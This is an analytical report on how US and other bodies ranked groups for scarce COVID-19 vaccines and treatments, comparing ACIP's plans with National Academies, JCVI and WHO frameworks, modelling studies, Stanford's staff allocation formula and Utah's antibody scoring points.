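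The options had changed, so this was not strictly a reversal. People aged 75 and over were a new group with a much stronger claim than everyone over 65 taken together. By 20 December their death rate was 719 per 100,000, compared with 188 for people aged 65 to 74. The older group made up about 8% of the population and 25% of hospital admissions for COVID-19. The pandemic had also worsened. Grace Lee, one of the members, said that the country was in a different place from a month or two earlier and that she was very worried about hospital capacity.

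The revision also weakened the argument based on racial disparities, which had earned essential workers +++ in November. Peter Szilagyi said he had favoured essential workers partly because so many belonged to minorities, and asked whether this was also true of frontline workers. Kathleen Dooling, presenting for the work group, replied that the racial make-up of the frontline group was closer to that of the whole population. Minorities were over-represented among the other essential workers, whom the new plan moved back to phase 1c. The frontline workers who stayed in 1b did have a stronger claim based on exposure than essential workers as a whole.

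ACIP approved the plan by 13 votes to 1. Henry Bernstein, who voted against it, supported both groups in phase 1b but wanted to add people aged 65 to 74, arguing that their risks were similar to those of people over 75. That is partly true of patients already in hospital, whose risk of dying was about 6 times that of young adults at ages 65 to 74 and about 8 times at ages 75 to 84. But in the population as a whole, the death rate was nearly four times as high in the older group. Other members expected phase 1c to begin within weeks, but Bernstein also pointed out that clinics had given only a small part of the doses delivered by then.

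Some members who voted yes had similar doubts. Pablo Sanchez thought that older people and those with high-risk conditions should come before some younger essential workers, but he accepted the plan because states needed guidance. The argument for holding back people aged 65 to 74 was that they would add 32 million people to a phase that already had 49 million, while supply was uncertain. MDedge quoted Helen Keipp Talbot as saying, "For every group we add, it means we subtract a group." In Healio's *Next phase of vaccinations should include patients over 75, essential workers* (2020), an outside expert said that the final groups would put a scarce vaccine where it had the most impact.

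CDC's later modelling supports the December plan as a way to prevent deaths. In *Modeling strategies for the allocation of SARS-CoV-2 vaccines in the United States*, Walker, Paul and colleagues (2022) modelled vaccinating 40 million people after healthcare personnel. Vaccinating people aged 65 and over averted 22.8% of deaths over six months. Vaccinating an equal mix of essential workers and people aged 75 and over averted 22.6% of deaths, and more infections than vaccinating those aged 65 and over. Vaccinating only high-risk adults averted 18.5% of deaths.

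Walker and colleagues did not model essential workers alone, so their results can't show how the November order would have affected deaths. However, *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Prioritization Strategies in the United States* (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2021) includes a simulation for California in which starting with older people averted 65% of deaths and starting with essential workers averted 33%.

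### Did the ratings decide the order?

ACIP was leaning towards essential workers well before it saw the plus-sign ratings. The August slides record support at the July meeting for giving the first doses to healthcare personnel and other essential workers. Members were then asked whether they agreed with vaccinating essential workers next if supply stayed short. On 30 October, Mary Chamberland of CDC presented the ethical case, which Physician's Weekly reported leaned towards workers because starting with either of the other groups might widen health inequities. A later Physician's Weekly article dated the committee's support for workers in phase 1b to the October meeting.

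In the November slides' summary of the August proposal, essential workers, high-risk adults and older adults all shared phase 1b. The work group therefore seems to have left their order undecided for part of the autumn, and comparing the groups criterion by criterion may have helped it choose.

However, the final ratings do not explain the phases well. Older adults rated at least as high as high-risk adults on every criterion, yet the two groups shared phase 1c. In total ratings across the six criteria, workers and older adults were one point apart, and older adults and high-risk adults were three points apart. The work group separated the phases at the smaller gap. A committee that built its phases from these totals would more naturally have put workers and older adults together. The minutes also do not record any member citing a rating as a reason. The members spoke about exposure and race,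 as they had before.

The ratings probably recorded a view the work group already held and made it look more settled than it was. Their main effect may have come from the tie on science, where the work group rated a difference in deaths as no difference. A member who agreed with the other ratings then had little reason to put older adults first, unless they cared a great deal about how willing each group was to be vaccinated. Members could have challenged the tie, since the model's results were in the same presentation, but the minutes don't record anyone doing so.

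The work group's published plus signs rated each group on each criterion, so anyone could see that the order depended on inequities and on the tie in science. The December slides that replaced them explain the new order in words, and an outsider can't work out from the slides how much more weight on deaths would have moved people aged 65 to 74 into phase 1b.

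## How did other bodies order the same groups, and which order would have saved more lives?

The US National Academies, the UK's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) and WHO also set priorities for COVID-19 vaccine between September and December 2020. They had much the same evidence as ACIP about who caught the virus and who died of it, but none put essential workers as a whole ahead of older adults.

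### Four kinds of risk

The National Academies' *Framework for Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) rated 13 groups as high (H), medium (M) or low (L) on four criteria: the risk of catching the virus, the risk of severe illness or death once infected, the harm to society if members of the group fell ill, and the risk of passing the virus on. Each rating compares a typical member of the group with the general population. The totals in the last column are a reconstruction that counts L, M and H as 1, 2 and 3 and weights the criteria equally.

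| Phase | Group | Infection | Severe illness or death | Harm to society | Transmission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | High-risk health workers | H | M | H | H | 11 |
| 1a | First responders | H | M | H | H | 11 |
| 1b | People with two or more high-risk conditions | M | H | M | M | 9 |
| 1b | Older adults in care homes or crowded housing | H | H | L | M | 9 |
| 2 | Teachers, school staff and child care workers | H | M | H | H | 11 |
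| 2 | Critical workers in high-risk settings | H | M | H | M | 10 |
| 2 | People with moderate-risk conditions | M | M | M | M | 8 |
| 2 | People in homeless shelters or group homes, and staff | H | H | L | H | 10 |
| 2 | Prisoners and prison staff | H | M | L | H | 9 |
| 2 | All other older adults | M | H | L | L | 7 |
| 3 | Young adults | H | L | M | H | 9 |
| 3 | Children | M | L | M | H | 8 |
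| 3 | Other workers in important industries | M | M | M | M | 8 |

Adding the ratings would put most older adults last, behind children. The committee refused to weight or add the criteria because they interact. A person's chance of dying of COVID-19 is the chance of infection multiplied by the chance of death once infected, so a high risk of infection causes few deaths in a group whose members almost always survive. Adding the ratings instead gives young adults the same 9 points as care-home residents. It also treats very different gaps as equal. The committee cites a risk of death 90 times as high at ages 65 to 74 as at ages 18 to 29, but the two groups' ratings for this risk are two steps apart, as are their ratings for transmission.

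The ratings alone don't explain the phases. Teachers have the same four ratings as first responders, such as firefighters, but come later. People in homeless shelters rate at least as high as older adults in crowded housing on every criterion and higher on at least one, but they also come later. The committee had also judged that the first doses should prevent severe illness and death and keep health and emergency services running. It thought slowing the spread could wait until there were enough doses to affect it, and nobody yet knew whether the vaccines would stop transmission. The committee also argued that death is irreversible, while a country can at least partly recover from a recession or a term of online teaching.

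Most critical workers therefore came in phase 2. They had high ratings for infection and harm to society, but a medium one for severe illness or death. The committee avoided the term "essential worker" because many people in essential industries can work from home. Only workers who could not avoid exposure qualified for phase 2, and the rest waited for phase 3. Most older adults also came in phase 2, because many could protect themselves by staying at home. All groups within a phase had equal priority, so the National Academies did not choose between workers and older adults, as ACIP had to.

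The National Academies also had no separate criterion for health inequities. The committee expected its four risk criteria to favour disadvantaged groups indirectly, because their members more often work on site, live in crowded homes and have chronic illnesses. It then proposed using the Social Vulnerability Index within each phase. ACIP's November order, by contrast, depended on its separate criterion for inequities.

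### One measure in Britain

JCVI's *Advice on priority groups for COVID-19 vaccination* (2020) ranked nine groups. Care-home residents and their carers came first, followed by people aged 80 and over together with frontline health and social care workers. The next three groups were people aged 75 and over, 70 and over, and 65 and over. Younger adults with high-risk conditions came sixth, and the last three groups were people aged 60 and over, 55 and over, and 50 and over. People under 70 who were extremely vulnerable for medical reasons shared the fourth group with those aged 70 to 74, because their risk of death was about the same.

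The order corresponds to the number of people that the programme would have to vaccinate to prevent one death:

number needed to vaccinate = 1 / (risk of death without the vaccine × share of deaths the vaccine prevents)

If 1 person in 1,000 would otherwise die and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths, about 1,100 people must be vaccinated to prevent one death. Using a single measure avoids the need for weights, but choosing it is a value judgement, because this one leaves out the benefit of preventing illness that people survive. As well as using this number, JCVI gave health workers priority to protect the health service and its patients.

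JCVI looked at infection and death by occupation and decided against giving any other jobs priority. It estimated that the nine groups covered about 99% of preventable deaths, including deaths from exposure at work. That estimate is a good reason to think the first phase would miss few workers at high risk of death. It supports the order within that phase less well, because a healthy 52-year-old bus driver still had to wait for group nine.

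JCVI accepted that some ethnic minorities had higher rates of infection and death, and *COVID-19 vaccine and health inequalities* (Campos-Matos and Mandal, 2020) examined what this meant for priorities. The committee responded mainly by asking health authorities to adapt their communications and clinics to people with poorer access. It therefore treated inequality largely as a problem of reaching people within each priority group, while ACIP also used it to order the groups.

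In April 2021 the JCVI considered occupation again, this time for people under 50. Some jobs carried a higher risk, mainly for men in their forties. But the committee again chose age, because doctors' records did not reliably show people's jobs, data on exposure were missing for many occupations, and modelling suggested that vaccinating quickly mattered most (JCVI, 2021). The decision depended heavily on feasibility, a criterion on which ACIP had rated essential workers and older adults equal.

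### WHO's list and its later stages

In September 2020, WHO published a framework of values from its advisory group on immunisation, which sets out twelve objectives and lists the groups whose vaccination would serve each one (WHO, 2020). The advisers did not rank the objectives or the groups, because the right order would depend on the state of the epidemic, the vaccines available and the number of doses.

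Ranking the groups by how often each appears in this list would be a mistake. Essential workers who cannot keep their distance from others fit under three objectives: reducing deaths and disease, keeping essential services going, and protecting people who take risks for everyone else. The table lists older adults only under the first. Workers would outscore them three to one, and the score would be the same if the death rate among older adults doubled. The third objective comes from the principle of *reciprocity*, which the National Academies rejected as too vague to identify who should benefit. WHO itself warned that countries could not take their priorities directly from the list.

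The advisers did put the groups in order two months later, ten days before ACIP's November meeting. Under the roadmap from WHO (2020), a country where the virus is spreading widely uses the first doses, enough for up to 10% of its population, for high-risk health workers and then older adults. The next 10% covers the remaining older adults, people with high-risk conditions, disadvantaged groups with a significantly higher risk of severe disease, and some teachers. Workers who cannot keep their distance come in a third stage. The same values lead to a different order in a country with no cases, because the first aim there is to stop imported infections from spreading. Older adults are added as supply grows.

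| Plan | Leading concern | Older adults | Workers outside health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIP, November | Ethics, after a tie on science | Aged 65 and over in phase 1c | All essential workers in phase 1b |
| ACIP, December | Deaths and the functioning of society | 75 and over in 1b, 65 to 74 in 1c | Frontline workers in 1b, other essential workers in 1c |
| National Academies | Severe illness, death and emergency services | Care homes and crowded housing in 1b, others in phase 2 | First responders in 1a, critical workers in phase 2, others in phase 3 |
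| JCVI | Deaths prevented per person vaccinated | First five groups, mostly by age | No priority by job |
| WHO, September | Twelve unranked objectives | Listed without a rank | Listed without a rank |
| WHO, November | Illness, death and the most critical services | First and second stages | Some teachers in the second stage, workers unable to keep their distance in the third |

### A comparison of 17.5 million plans

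Islam, Oraby and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy*, tested the final CDC plan, which followed ACIP's December recommendation. They divided the US population into 17 groups by age, health, job and living conditions. There are 4¹⁷, or about 17 billion, ways to assign these groups to four phases. They ruled out plans that vaccinated healthy people before otherwise similar people with high-risk conditions, or people with few contacts before otherwise similar people with many, which left 17.5 million plans.

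A computer model then simulated the epidemic under each plan until the end of 2021. It followed people as they became infected, infected others, and recovered or died, so it included the indirect protection people get when those around them are vaccinated. The table compares the CDC plan with the best plan for each measure.

| Plan | Deaths | Years of life lost | Cases with symptoms | All infections |
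|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 652,000 | 11.6 million | 38.1 million | 56.4 million |
| Fewest deaths | 651,000 | 11.6 million | 37.9 million | 56.2 million |
| Fewest years of life lost | 657,000 | 11.5 million | 37.3 million | 55.3 million |
| Fewest cases | 688,000 | 11.8 million | 36.6 million | 54.2 million |
| Fewest infections | 695,000 | 11.9 million | 36.6 million | 54.2 million |

The CDC plan had 0.19% more deaths than the plan with the fewest, a difference of about 1,200. Compared with the best plan for each measure, it also had about 4% more cases and infections and 0.97% more years of life lost. No plan was best on every measure. For example, people aged 75 and over with a high-risk condition who lived in crowded settings belonged in the first phase to minimise deaths, the second to minimise years of life lost, the third to minimise cases and the fourth to minimise infections.

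A committee choosing between the plan with the fewest deaths and the plan with the fewest cases has to decide how many cases count as much as one death. The plan with the fewest cases has about 37,000 more deaths and 1.3 million fewer cases than the other, so it ranks higher only if the committee would accept one more death to prevent about 35 cases.

No set of positive weights on these four measures ranks the CDC plan first, because the plan with the fewest deaths does slightly better on all of them. That plan differs from the CDC plan only in delaying three groups of older people without high-risk conditions. Islam and colleagues concede that separating older people by health may be impractical, especially in care homes, so the CDC plan may still have been the better one to carry out.

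Some of the model's assumptions favour workers. Without data, Islam and colleagues assumed that frontline workers had 2.6 times as many contacts as working-age adults outside essential jobs. They also assumed that 30% of every group would refuse the vaccine, although the survey that ACIP saw had found more reluctance among essential workers than among older adults. The model includes only 20 million other essential workers, compared with ACIP's 57 million, and assumes full protection immediately after the first dose. Varying several uncertain inputs changed the best plans only slightly, but assuming that the vaccine prevented symptoms without preventing infection moved older and sicker people earlier in the plan with the fewest deaths.

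Vaccine refusal affected the number of deaths far more than the fine details of the order did. If nobody had refused, the CDC plan would have led to about 580,000 deaths instead of 652,000.

### Lives saved per dose

In *Fairness and efficiency considerations in COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategies*, Rumpler, Feldman and colleagues (2023) compared people aged 65 to 74 living outside care homes with frontline workers outside health care. ACIP had put the workers a phase ahead in December 2020.

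They calculated how many deaths each policy would prevent among the vaccinated people themselves:

lives saved in a racial or ethnic group = doses the group receives × its death rate × vaccine effectiveness

The death rates were based on US deaths up to 30 January 2021. There was no national count of deaths among frontline workers, so Rumpler and colleagues multiplied the rate for people of the same age, race and state by 1.56, an estimate of the extra risk of severe disease for education workers. They assumed that later deaths would follow the same pattern and that the vaccine was 95% effective.

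Giving priority to people aged 65 to 74 saved 0.375 lives per 1,000 people vaccinated, while giving priority to frontline workers saved 0.066. That is one life saved for about every 2,700 older people or 15,000 workers vaccinated. In the table below, a ratio above 1 favours vaccinating people aged 65 to 74.

| Racial or ethnic group | Share of doses if ages 65–74 go first | Share if frontline workers go first | Ratio of lives saved | Ratio of years of life saved |
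|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 5.72 | 3.14 |
| White | 74.6% | 58.2% | 9.31 | 5.44 |
| Hispanic | 9.0% | 19.7% | 3.47 | 1.85 |
| Black | 10.0% | 13.2% | 5.09 | 2.77 |
| Asian | 4.7% | 5.4% | 4.95 | 2.79 |
| Two or more races | 0.9% | 2.6% | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.5% | 0.7% | 3.03 | 1.45 |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.54 | 0.73 |

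Putting older people ahead of frontline workers would give every minority group fewer doses but save more of its members' lives. Of 1,000 doses, Hispanic people would receive 90 if older people went first and 197 if frontline workers did. But the death rate was 95.2 per 100,000 among Hispanic people aged 65 to 74 and 12.6 among Hispanic frontline workers, so the 90 doses would save about 3.5 times as many lives as the 197.

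Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders were a possible exception on years of life. Their ratio of 0.73 favours workers, but the uncertainty interval of 0.47 to 1.07 includes 1, meaning no difference. The National Academies had chosen to count deaths instead, partly because counting years of life could discriminate against older people. They also expected the choice to make little practical difference in this pandemic, and for most groups in this comparison it didn't change which policy came out ahead.

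The advantage in lives saved held for every racial and ethnic group until frontline workers' extra risk reached about 2.5 times the average for similar people. Above that, Pacific Islanders did better when workers went first. The main limitation is that Rumpler and colleagues counted only direct protection. They also left out long COVID and hospital admissions and assumed equal uptake across racial and ethnic groups.

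### How can both 0.19% and 5.7 times be right?

The 0.19% is a share of all deaths in the country, including those that no order could have prevented, while the 5.7 is the ratio of lives saved when two groups receive the same number of doses. At the rates that Rumpler and colleagues used, vaccinating 30 million people aged 65 to 74 instead of 30 million frontline workers would save about 9,300 more lives, or 1.4% of the 652,000 deaths in the other study. A large ratio per dose can therefore have a small effect on the national total. The effect would be even smaller if the second group waited only a few weeks, but larger if more deaths lay ahead than Rumpler and colleagues assumed.

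The studies also differed in the plans they compared. Islam and colleagues compared the CDC plan with one that left frontline workers and people aged 65 to 74 in the phases the CDC had assigned them, so we can't tell from their 0.19% figure what would have happened if these two groups had swapped places.

The studies disagree about which of the two groups should go first. In Islam and colleagues' plan with the fewest deaths, frontline workers are a phase ahead of people aged 65 to 74 who live outside crowded settings. Indirect protection probably explains much of this difference. In the other study, vaccinating workers would save as many lives as vaccinating older people only if, for each worker's life saved, it also saved about 4.7 people whom workers would otherwise have infected. That number would be higher if vaccinating older people also protected others. Rumpler and colleagues cite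 a model in which vaccinating workers early prevented more deaths, but it assumed strict social distancing and a vaccine that strongly reduced transmission.

The evidence doesn't settle the December choice between frontline workers and people aged 65 to 74, and CDC's later modelling found almost no difference in deaths between two similar options. The November order is much harder to defend as a way to save lives, because it put all essential workers ahead of even the oldest adults. Of the plans Islam and colleagues compared, the one with the fewest deaths puts people over 75 with high-risk conditions level with frontline workers and ahead of other essential workers.

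### Equity by doses or by deaths averted

A committee that scores options on equity has to decide what it wants to distribute fairly. The figures from Rumpler and colleagues can be used to calculate three measures, which don't all rank the same group first.

| Measure for racial and ethnic minorities | Ages 65–74 first | Frontline workers first | Group that scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of doses | 25% | 42% | Frontline workers |
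| Lives saved per million people vaccinated | 183 | 45 | Ages 65–74 |
| Share of all lives saved | 49% | 69% | Frontline workers |

ACIP rated essential workers +++ on inequities mainly because of who belonged to the group, which is closer to the first measure. If the work group had used the second measure and swapped the two groups' ratings, older adults would have led 16 to 13 on the six criteria instead of trailing 14 to 15. The study's groups differ from those in the November plan, so this shows only how much the choice of measure can matter.

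Rumpler and colleagues argue that if the vaccine is a means of saving lives, the older group should come first however much weight a committee gives to the hardest-hit groups, because vaccinating older people first saves more lives both overall and within those groups. This argument works only for lives saved by directly protecting the people vaccinated. It fails if a committee also values the doses themselves, for instance as a sign of equal respect or because they let people work without fear.

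The third measure is a poor guide on its own, because minorities' share of the lives saved can rise when a policy saves fewer White people, even if it saves no more people from minorities.

Rumpler and colleagues suggest two alternatives that could save more lives and reduce racial disparities: lower age limits for some groups, or extra doses for high-risk areas. They note that in 2020, Hispanic people aged 45 to 54 had a higher death rate than White people aged 55 to 64.

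### Did the plan depart from its own principles?

Parker and colleagues accept ACIP's three ethical principles but argue that its final plan departed from them in four ways.

Parker and colleagues first object that phase 1a covered too many health workers. ACIP's definition included anyone in a health care setting with potential direct or indirect exposure, and hospitals applied it to laboratory researchers and people working from home. In January 2021, more than half of the distributed doses were sitting in freezers while people at high risk waited. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that logistics caused much of the delay, but they would have followed the National Academies and started with a smaller group. A broad group has a practical advantage, since hospitals can vaccinate their own staff quickly while authorities prepare clinics for everyone else. WHO gave a similar reason for starting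 with health workers, though only those at high risk.

The second complaint is about the age limit of 75. About half of deaths had occurred among people under 75, and a healthy person of 75 went ahead of someone of 73 with diabetes and advanced heart failure. About 10% of White Americans were 75 or older, compared with less than 5% of minorities, so Parker and colleagues conclude that the limit worsened inequities. That conclusion relies partly on access to doses, and the comparison of frontline workers with people aged 65 to 74 shows that better access does not always mean better survival. But those results also support lowering the limit to 65, as the federal government and most states did. A simple age limit is quick to apply, as JCVI stressed, but Parker and colleagues reply that clinics could have checked a person's address on the same document as their age.

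Their third complaint is that ACIP did not direct extra vaccine to the places with the most disease or disadvantage. They report that equal vaccination rates in Chicago could have prevented 75% of deaths in the least vaccinated quarter of the city during two waves. They also criticise the government for dividing doses among states by population during a regional surge. The National Academies, whose plan they hold up as a model, were closer to the government on this point. The Academies thought that dividing doses by population, apart from a 10% reserve, would save time.

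The fourth complaint is that ACIP gave little guidance on who should go first within a phase. Phases ranged from 24 million to 129 million people, and many health departments offered appointments to whoever booked first, which favoured people with free time and good internet access. Parker and colleagues wanted authorities to enrol everyone automatically and draw names by lottery. That would probably have been fairer, but they don't estimate how long it would have taken to set up.

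Parker and colleagues blame these problems partly on ACIP's failure to rank or weight its principles, which let the public assume that each phase was best on all three. They also say ACIP should have used models to estimate how many lives each choice would save. ACIP did see such a model for the order of the main groups, but they are right that it needed similar estimates for the age limit and for the effect on inequities.

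The lack of weights also makes it harder to show that the plan broke its own principles. When principles conflict, any plan will do worse on one of them than some alternative, so a poor result on one principle doesn't prove that the whole plan was inconsistent. The criticism is strongest where another plan would have done better on every principle. For example, doses left in freezers helped nobody, and sending more vaccine to hard-hit poor areas could have both saved lives and reduced disparities. The criticism is weaker where ACIP had to give up a more precise measure of risk to move faster, because ACIP had not specified in its principles how much delay was acceptable.

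## What happened when points formulas ranked individual people?

ACIP's phases put hospital staff first but did not specify which staff members should go first. Some hospitals and state health departments settled such questions with points formulas like those New Zealand uses for surgical waiting lists.

Some points estimate a person's risk. A score with two points for diabetes and one for high blood pressure implies that diabetes adds more to a patient's chance of going into hospital, which researchers can check against hospital records. Other points express a value judgement, such as that a child should get donor lungs before an adult, so researchers can't use records to determine whether being a child should be worth 20 points or 10.

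*Development of COVIDVax Model to Estimate the Risk of SARS-CoV-2–Related Death* tests a model that estimates the risk of dying of COVID-19 for 7.6 million US veterans. It compares three orders of vaccination: by the model's score, starting with the top 5%; by age, starting with people aged 90 and over; and by the CDC's phases. Age is hard for any such score to improve on, because it is the strongest predictor of death from COVID-19 and clinics need no special tools to use it.

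Even an accurate risk score depends on a value judgement, because someone has to choose which risk it estimates. A score for infection risk might rank a 28-year-old doctor on a COVID-19 ward first, while a score for risk of death might rank a 68-year-old colleague higher.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to choose who would get its first 5,000 COVID-19 vaccine doses. The list included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors training in a specialty after medical school, according to Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). Many of the residents treated COVID-19 patients, and the hospital had asked them that same week to volunteer for extra work in intensive care, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines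 Were Designated for Medical Residents*. The chief residents complained that the list included senior faculty who had worked from home since March.

The formula gave each employee between 0 and 3.48 points, according to a slide that the hospital confirmed to The Stanford Daily (*Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, 2020). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures of automated systems, groups the formula's factors into age, job and state guidance. The table below lists what earned points in each category.

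| Category | What earned points |
|---|---|
| Age | Being 65 or over, or 25 or under |
| Job | Prevalence of COVID-19 in the employee's job role and department |
| Job | Percentage positive for COVID-19 in the employee's job role and department |
| Job | The job role's share of all COVID-19 tests collected at Stanford |
| State guidance | The California Department of Public Health's guidelines |

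Residents were at a disadvantage on age because most were too old for the lower band and far too young for the upper one. The Washington Post's *Stanford apologizes for coronavirus vaccine plan that left out many front-line doctors* (2020) gives the ages of two residents, who were 28 and 29.

The first two job measures may have counted one concern twice. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) calls them "oddly similar". One may have been the share of all staff who had caught the virus and the other the share of tests that came back positive, but a department with many infections would usually score high on both. The third measure is harder to defend as a sign of risk, because a job role's share of the hospital's tests depends partly on how many people hold that job and how often the hospital tests them.

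None of the three measures recorded whether an employee currently worked with COVID-19 patients. An infection caught at a family dinner could raise a department's figures as much as one caught on a ward.

Residents also move between departments during their training. A chief resident explained in an email that residents had no assigned "location" for the calculation, and that this and their age had put them at a disadvantage.

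An invented example shows how these features could combine. Suppose age is worth up to 0.5 points and each of the two infection measures up to 1 point. A 66-year-old who works from home for a department with a quarter of the highest infection level gets 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 point. A 28-year-old resident on the most affected ward should get 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 points. But if the hospital's records show no department for the resident, and the formula counts the blank as zero, the resident gets no points. Counting the blank as zero assumes the lowest possible risk, and because the two infection measures overlap, one missing fact removes the points for both.

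### Was the formula wrong, or was its aim?

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in hospital software, looked at the slide and thought the formula put too much weight on who would fall seriously ill and too little on who would be infected (Government Technology, *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*). Ross and Brodwin (2020) similarly argue in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* that Stanford had to decide whether it most wanted to prevent deaths or infections, and that its formula seems to have favored preventing deaths.

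If preventing deaths among staff had been the only aim, putting older doctors first might well have been right. The National Academies cited a 90-fold higher risk of death for older people. If that figure applies once someone is infected, a resident in their twenties would have to be about 90 times as likely to catch the virus as a 68-year-old colleague to face the same risk of dying. Ward work did raise residents' risk of infection, but probably not by that much relative to older staff, who could also catch the virus outside the hospital.

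However, health workers were given vaccine in December, ahead of other people of the same age, mainly because they met infected patients and hospitals needed them at work, rather than to prevent deaths among staff. Sharif Vakili, one of the residents, told The Stanford Daily that a hospital administrator had no greater risk of catching the virus than a supermarket cashier. Whitney Robinson, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, criticised the formula for applying an age priority to people selected for their exposure. Age is a good criterion for ranking a whole population by risk of death, but using it within a hospital can move vaccine away from the people whose work was the reason for sending it there.

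Adding the points made this worse, for the same reason the National Academies refused to add their ratings. A person's risk of dying is the chance of infection multiplied by the chance of death if infected, so age should matter less for someone with little exposure. But a sum gives a 68-year-old who sees patients only by video as many points for age as one who works in the emergency department.

Niraj Sehgal, Stanford Health Care's chief medical officer, said the formula used variables similar to those at other hospitals, and that the order depended on their weights. More weight on severe illness, or on the communities hit hardest by the virus, could move younger staff down the list, while more weight on direct care of COVID-19 patients would move a different group down, "perhaps at the expense of other equity goals". This is a fair account of the value judgement, but the missing departments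 would have distorted the ranking under any weights that counted the job measures.

The size of the first delivery also mattered. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that most residents and fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty) were within the formula's first 10,000 doses. The leaders had not realised that almost none were within the first 5,000, "given the impact of age on the allocation". Checking the list at the actual cut-off would have revealed the problem, which might not have been visible in a check of the whole list.

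### How Stanford corrected the list

At first, a manager told protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work". Stanford's leaders later took full responsibility and admitted that they should have acted sooner. Ross and Brodwin stress that people wrote the rules by hand, so machine learning did not cause the result.

The chief residents wrote that the hospital's leaders had found the error on Tuesday 15 December and decided not to revise the list before releasing it. Sehgal declined to comment on whether the leaders had known of an error in the formula. He said the mistake was that lists meant for review had gone out and staff had taken them as final, and that the hospital began correcting course on Thursday morning.

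After a protest on Friday 18 December, Stanford dropped the formula and asked departments to name the people at highest risk. The revised plan still considered age and health, but it first sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure. Emergency departments, intensive care and COVID-19 units came first, then other parts of the hospital, then outpatient clinics and remote work. By Monday night, the hospital had vaccinated more than 600 residents and fellows. Some faculty gave up their places, and the surgery department's chair asked those on the first list to bring a resident to take their dose.

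Nearby hospitals had avoided the problem with simpler rules. UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco put everyone, including cleaners, who worked in its COVID-19 units and emergency rooms in one priority group, and at least some employees got their appointments by lottery. Nurses and residents made up just over half of the first 896 people it vaccinated. Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital system, never considered a formula and relied on its clinical and operational leaders. Karen Hao, who reported on Stanford for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that many hospitals she contacted used a simpler rule, usually based only on an employee's department.

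But a points formula can work for hospital staff if the data are good. Providence Health, a Seattle-based system, asked more than 200,000 employees and contractors about their roles and locations before calculating their risk scores. It then invited the highest-risk group first and had fully vaccinated 75,000 workers by early 2021, according to San Jose Inside's *Where do coronavirus vaccine doses go and who gets them*. Asking about location would have filled the gap in the residents' records at Stanford.

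Stanford could also have tested its formula with little effort. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that the hospital could have emailed staff a trial version and asked them to enter their job, age and level of training. The replies would have shown how few residents were near the top. A trial like this can't determine what the weights should be, but it lets the people who chose them see the resulting ranking before doses are allocated.

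### Utah's points for scarce COVID-19 treatments

Utah's formula was closer to a true risk score. In 2020 the state began using points to decide which patients could have monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that help keep people with early COVID-19 out of hospital. A committee of doctors, pharmacists and ethicists set the points using data on more than 100,000 Utahns who had tested positive.

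Utah removed two items from its COVID treatment scoring formula in January 2022. The table below combines figures from KSL's *Utah health officials say review of COVID treatment scoring has nothing to ...* and the Utah Crisis Standards of Care Workgroup's *Utah Crisis Standards of Care Scarce COVID Therapeutics Allocation Guidelines* (2022).

| Risk factor | Points before the change | Points from 20 January 2022 |
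|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.5 per decade (2.5 at ages 41 to 50) | The same |
| Diabetes | 2 | 2 |
| Obesity | 2 | 2 |
| Non-white race or Hispanic ethnicity | 2 | 0 |
| Male sex | 1 | 0 |
| High blood pressure, heart failure, chronic kidney disease and several other conditions | 1 each | 1 each |
| New shortness of breath | 1 | 1 |

Patients qualified for antibody treatment by reaching a threshold score, which Utah changed as supplies changed. In October 2021, nurses and clinic places were scarcer than doses, and the state used only 43% of its weekly capacity. In the Health and Human Services Interim Committee's *Report on Monoclonal Antibody Therapy* (2021), state officials therefore proposed lowering the threshold for unvaccinated patients from 5 points to 4. By early January 2022, the omicron variant had made two of the three antibody products ineffective, and the threshold was 7.5. When Utah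 dropped the points for race and sex later that month, it set the threshold at 6.

Vaccinated patients needed higher scores to qualify because they were much less likely to become seriously ill. Under the January guidelines the difference was two points, so being unvaccinated counted as much toward qualifying as having diabetes.

Four unvaccinated 45-year-olds with obesity and no other condition on the list would each get 2.5 points for age and 2 for obesity, or 4.5 in all. The old formula then added points for race and sex.

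| Patient | Old score | Threshold of 5 (October 2021) | Threshold of 7.5 (early January 2022) | New score, threshold of 6 (from 20 January) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White woman | 4.5 | No | No | 4.5, no |
| White man | 5.5 | Yes | No | 4.5, no |
| Hispanic woman | 6.5 | Yes | No | 4.5, no |
| Hispanic man | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | 4.5, no |

The race points determined whether a woman qualified in October and whether a man qualified in early January. They would have made no difference to either under the proposed threshold of 4, which all four patients exceeded without them. A fixed number of points can therefore change the outcome only for patients who would otherwise fall just below the threshold.

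### Did the points match the risk?

The state defended the race points with statistics. Tom Hudachko, a health department spokesman, said that non-white and Hispanic patients were 35 to 50% more likely to be hospitalised, according to research that considered age, sex, symptoms, chronic conditions and where people lived. If that is right, a score that ignores race underestimates these patients' risk. Two patients with the same total would then have different chances of needing a hospital bed, and treating the one at higher risk would prevent more admissions.

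Evidence that a factor predicts risk isn't enough to justify giving it two points. Utah gave half a point per decade of age, so two points equaled 40 years. The October slides show that, under a threshold of 4, a woman with no other risk factors would qualify at 71, but a Black woman would qualify at 31.

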